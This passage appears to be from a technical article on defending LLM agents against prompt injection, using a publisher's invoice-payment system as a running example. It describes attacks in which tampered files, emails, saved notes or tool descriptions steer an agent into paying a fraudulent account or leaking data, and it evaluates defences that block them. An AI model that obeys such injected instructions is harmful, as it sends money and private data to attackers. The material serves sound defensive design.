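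Randori completed more tasks because its planner could endorse particular values, but both successful attacks on it exploited this feature. The user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With endorsement switched off, Randori blocked this attack but also failed some legitimate tasks of the same kind. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and treats it as outside the threats its system addresses. However, the publisher's job is to pay what a stranger's document asks for, so it needs an independent way to check the document.

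### How much a narrow field can carry

A field with *n* permitted values can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of information. This limits how finely an attacker who completely controls the reader model can choose what the next program receives:

| Field | Permitted values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 2 | 1 |
| One of four currencies | 4 | 2 |
| A date in the next 90 days | 90 | 6.5 |
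| One of 200 suppliers | 200 | 7.6 |
| An amount up to £15,000, in pence | 1.5 million | 20.5 |
| A British sort code and account number | 100 trillion | 46.5 |
| 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000¹⁰⁰ | about 1,660 |

The publisher's note field belongs in the last row because, unlike a currency field with four permitted codes, it has room for an account number and a persuasive reason to use it.

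For this reason, FIDES can treat values from a small set as safe enough to trust, although its developers did not use that option in their evaluation. Garby and colleagues show how to write the same rule in LLMbda, but note that it would not help their banking agent much, since account numbers and amounts don't come from small sets.

The number of bits measures how many outcomes an attacker can choose between, not how much harm those outcomes cause. If the reader model can output only "approve" or "reject", and "approve" pays the invoice, an attacker needs only one bit to steal £12,480. The limit also applies per message, so an attacker who sends 500 invoices gets 500 choices. CaMeL's retry loop shows how a program can reveal a long secret one bit at a time. The publisher should therefore check what the worst permitted value of each field would do.

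### Ordinary safeguards

Several older security measures work whether or not a model is involved. The most useful for payments is to compare the model's output with records that outsiders can't edit. The publisher has an account number on file for Calder Paper and a purchase order for the paper. If ordinary code uses the account on file and checks the total against the order, the email no longer determines where the money goes or how much the publisher pays.

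Parameterised queries stop SQL commands in a supplier's name from running, but the name can still influence a language model that reads it.

Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs. Wen and colleagues tested two defences of this kind. Tool Filter, which restricts an agent to the tools it needs for the task, lowered the attack success rate from 30.7% to 8.3%. Progent, which applies a permission policy to each call, lowered it to 7.2%. The agents completed nearly as many tasks as before, so these defences reduce task completion less than CaMeL does. But they don't help when the attacker misuses a tool that the task requires, for example by sending a fraudulent invoice to an agent that pays bills.

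A sandbox limits the damage from code. SPA can run a tool in a container with no network access, read-only files, and a time limit. But some tools need outside access to be useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a deceived agent can send private data in a plausible message. A check on where the data came from could stop that message, so the paper recommends using both.

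A person can also approve each important action, but Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without looking, and that attackers can deceive the person too. A clerk at the publisher who has to approve all 200 month-end invoices could easily miss a fraudulent one, but will probably be more careful if asked to approve only the five that don't match an order. The approval screen should show the account and amount directly from the publisher's records, because a summary written by a manipulated model could mislead the clerk.

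### Rebuilding the invoice system

The publisher can combine these measures. The reader model still receives the email and has no tools, but its record no longer contains any free text:

```json
{
  "supplier": "calder_paper",
  "invoice_number": "CP2208",
  "order": 7731,
  "net": 10400.00,
  "tax": 2080.00,
  "amount": 12480.00,
  "currency": "GBP",
  "due_date": "2027-01-15",
  "mentions_bank_change": false
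}
```

The supplier comes from a fixed list that includes "unknown", so the mask doesn't force the model to name the wrong company. The invoice number may contain only a few capital letters and digits.

Ordinary code then does most of what the acting model used to do. It adds the net amount and the tax, looks up order 7731 with a parameterised query, and checks the supplier, the total and the delivery. It also checks that nobody has already paid for the order. If everything matches, the code schedules the payment. The payment tool now takes only the publisher's own reference for the order and gets the rest, including the account number and the amount, from the publisher's records.

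This check is a form of endorsement. Girrens and Wang suggest that future systems could raise a value's trust level after an explicit check, which here is whether the value matches the order. The code still uses the email to choose which order to look up, so a fraudster could get a genuine order paid early, but the money would go to Calder Paper.

The acting model handles only invoices that fail a check. It receives the record without the invoice number, along with a list of the failed checks. It can request a delivery report or refer the case to a person, but it can't pay the invoice. If the email mentions new bank details, the code holds the payment until someone in finance has phoned the supplier on the number already on file.

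| Attack | What happens in the new system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The email asks for payment to a new account | The payment tool uses the account on file | Excluded |
| The email contains an instruction for the acting model | No free text from the email reaches that model | Excluded |
| A saved note or a tool description contains a fraudulent account number | The payment tool has no field for it | Excluded |
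| A supplier asks for private data in the payment reference | Code writes the reference | Excluded |
| An invoice charges more than the order | The totals don't match, so a person reviews it | Excluded from automatic payment |
| An invoice covers goods that never arrived | Code checks the delivery record, which may be wrong | Less likely |
| A fraudster asks finance to change the account on file | Finance phones the number it already has | Less likely |
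| Many emails falsely mention a change of bank | The code holds each payment and a person investigates | Still possible, but causes delay instead of theft |

"Excluded" means the attack fails even if both models do exactly what the attacker wants. This guarantee still depends on correct code and on who can edit the supplier file. If the reader model had a tool that could update that file, the first row of the table would no longer be true.

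The field about bank details can only be true or false, but an attacker may still control it. The publisher has set up the process so that a wrong value does fairly little harm. Wrongly setting the field to "true" delays a payment, while wrongly setting it to "false" sends the money to Calder Paper's old account, which is inconvenient if the company really has changed accounts but doesn't benefit a fraudster.

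Training and filters are still useful in this system, mainly for the reader model. They make wrong records less common, so people have fewer invoices to review. The publisher no longer relies on them to protect the account number.

The new system does less than the old one. It can't act on unexpected messages, such as a supplier's offer of a discount for payment by Friday or a request to split a payment between two companies. Electricity bills and freelancers' invoices often have no purchase order, so each needs a person to handle it or a new rule. The publisher can't pay a new supplier until somebody adds it to the file. The publisher also has to record orders and deliveries accurately, which may cost more than running the models.

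A company whose work varies more than this can't replace its acting model with a few fixed checks. It could use CaMeL, but He and colleagues found that it used about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent and completed roughly 20% fewer tasks. It could instead use a more flexible design such as AgentSys and accept that some attacks may succeed. In that case, it would be safer to give the agent only tools with reversible effects.
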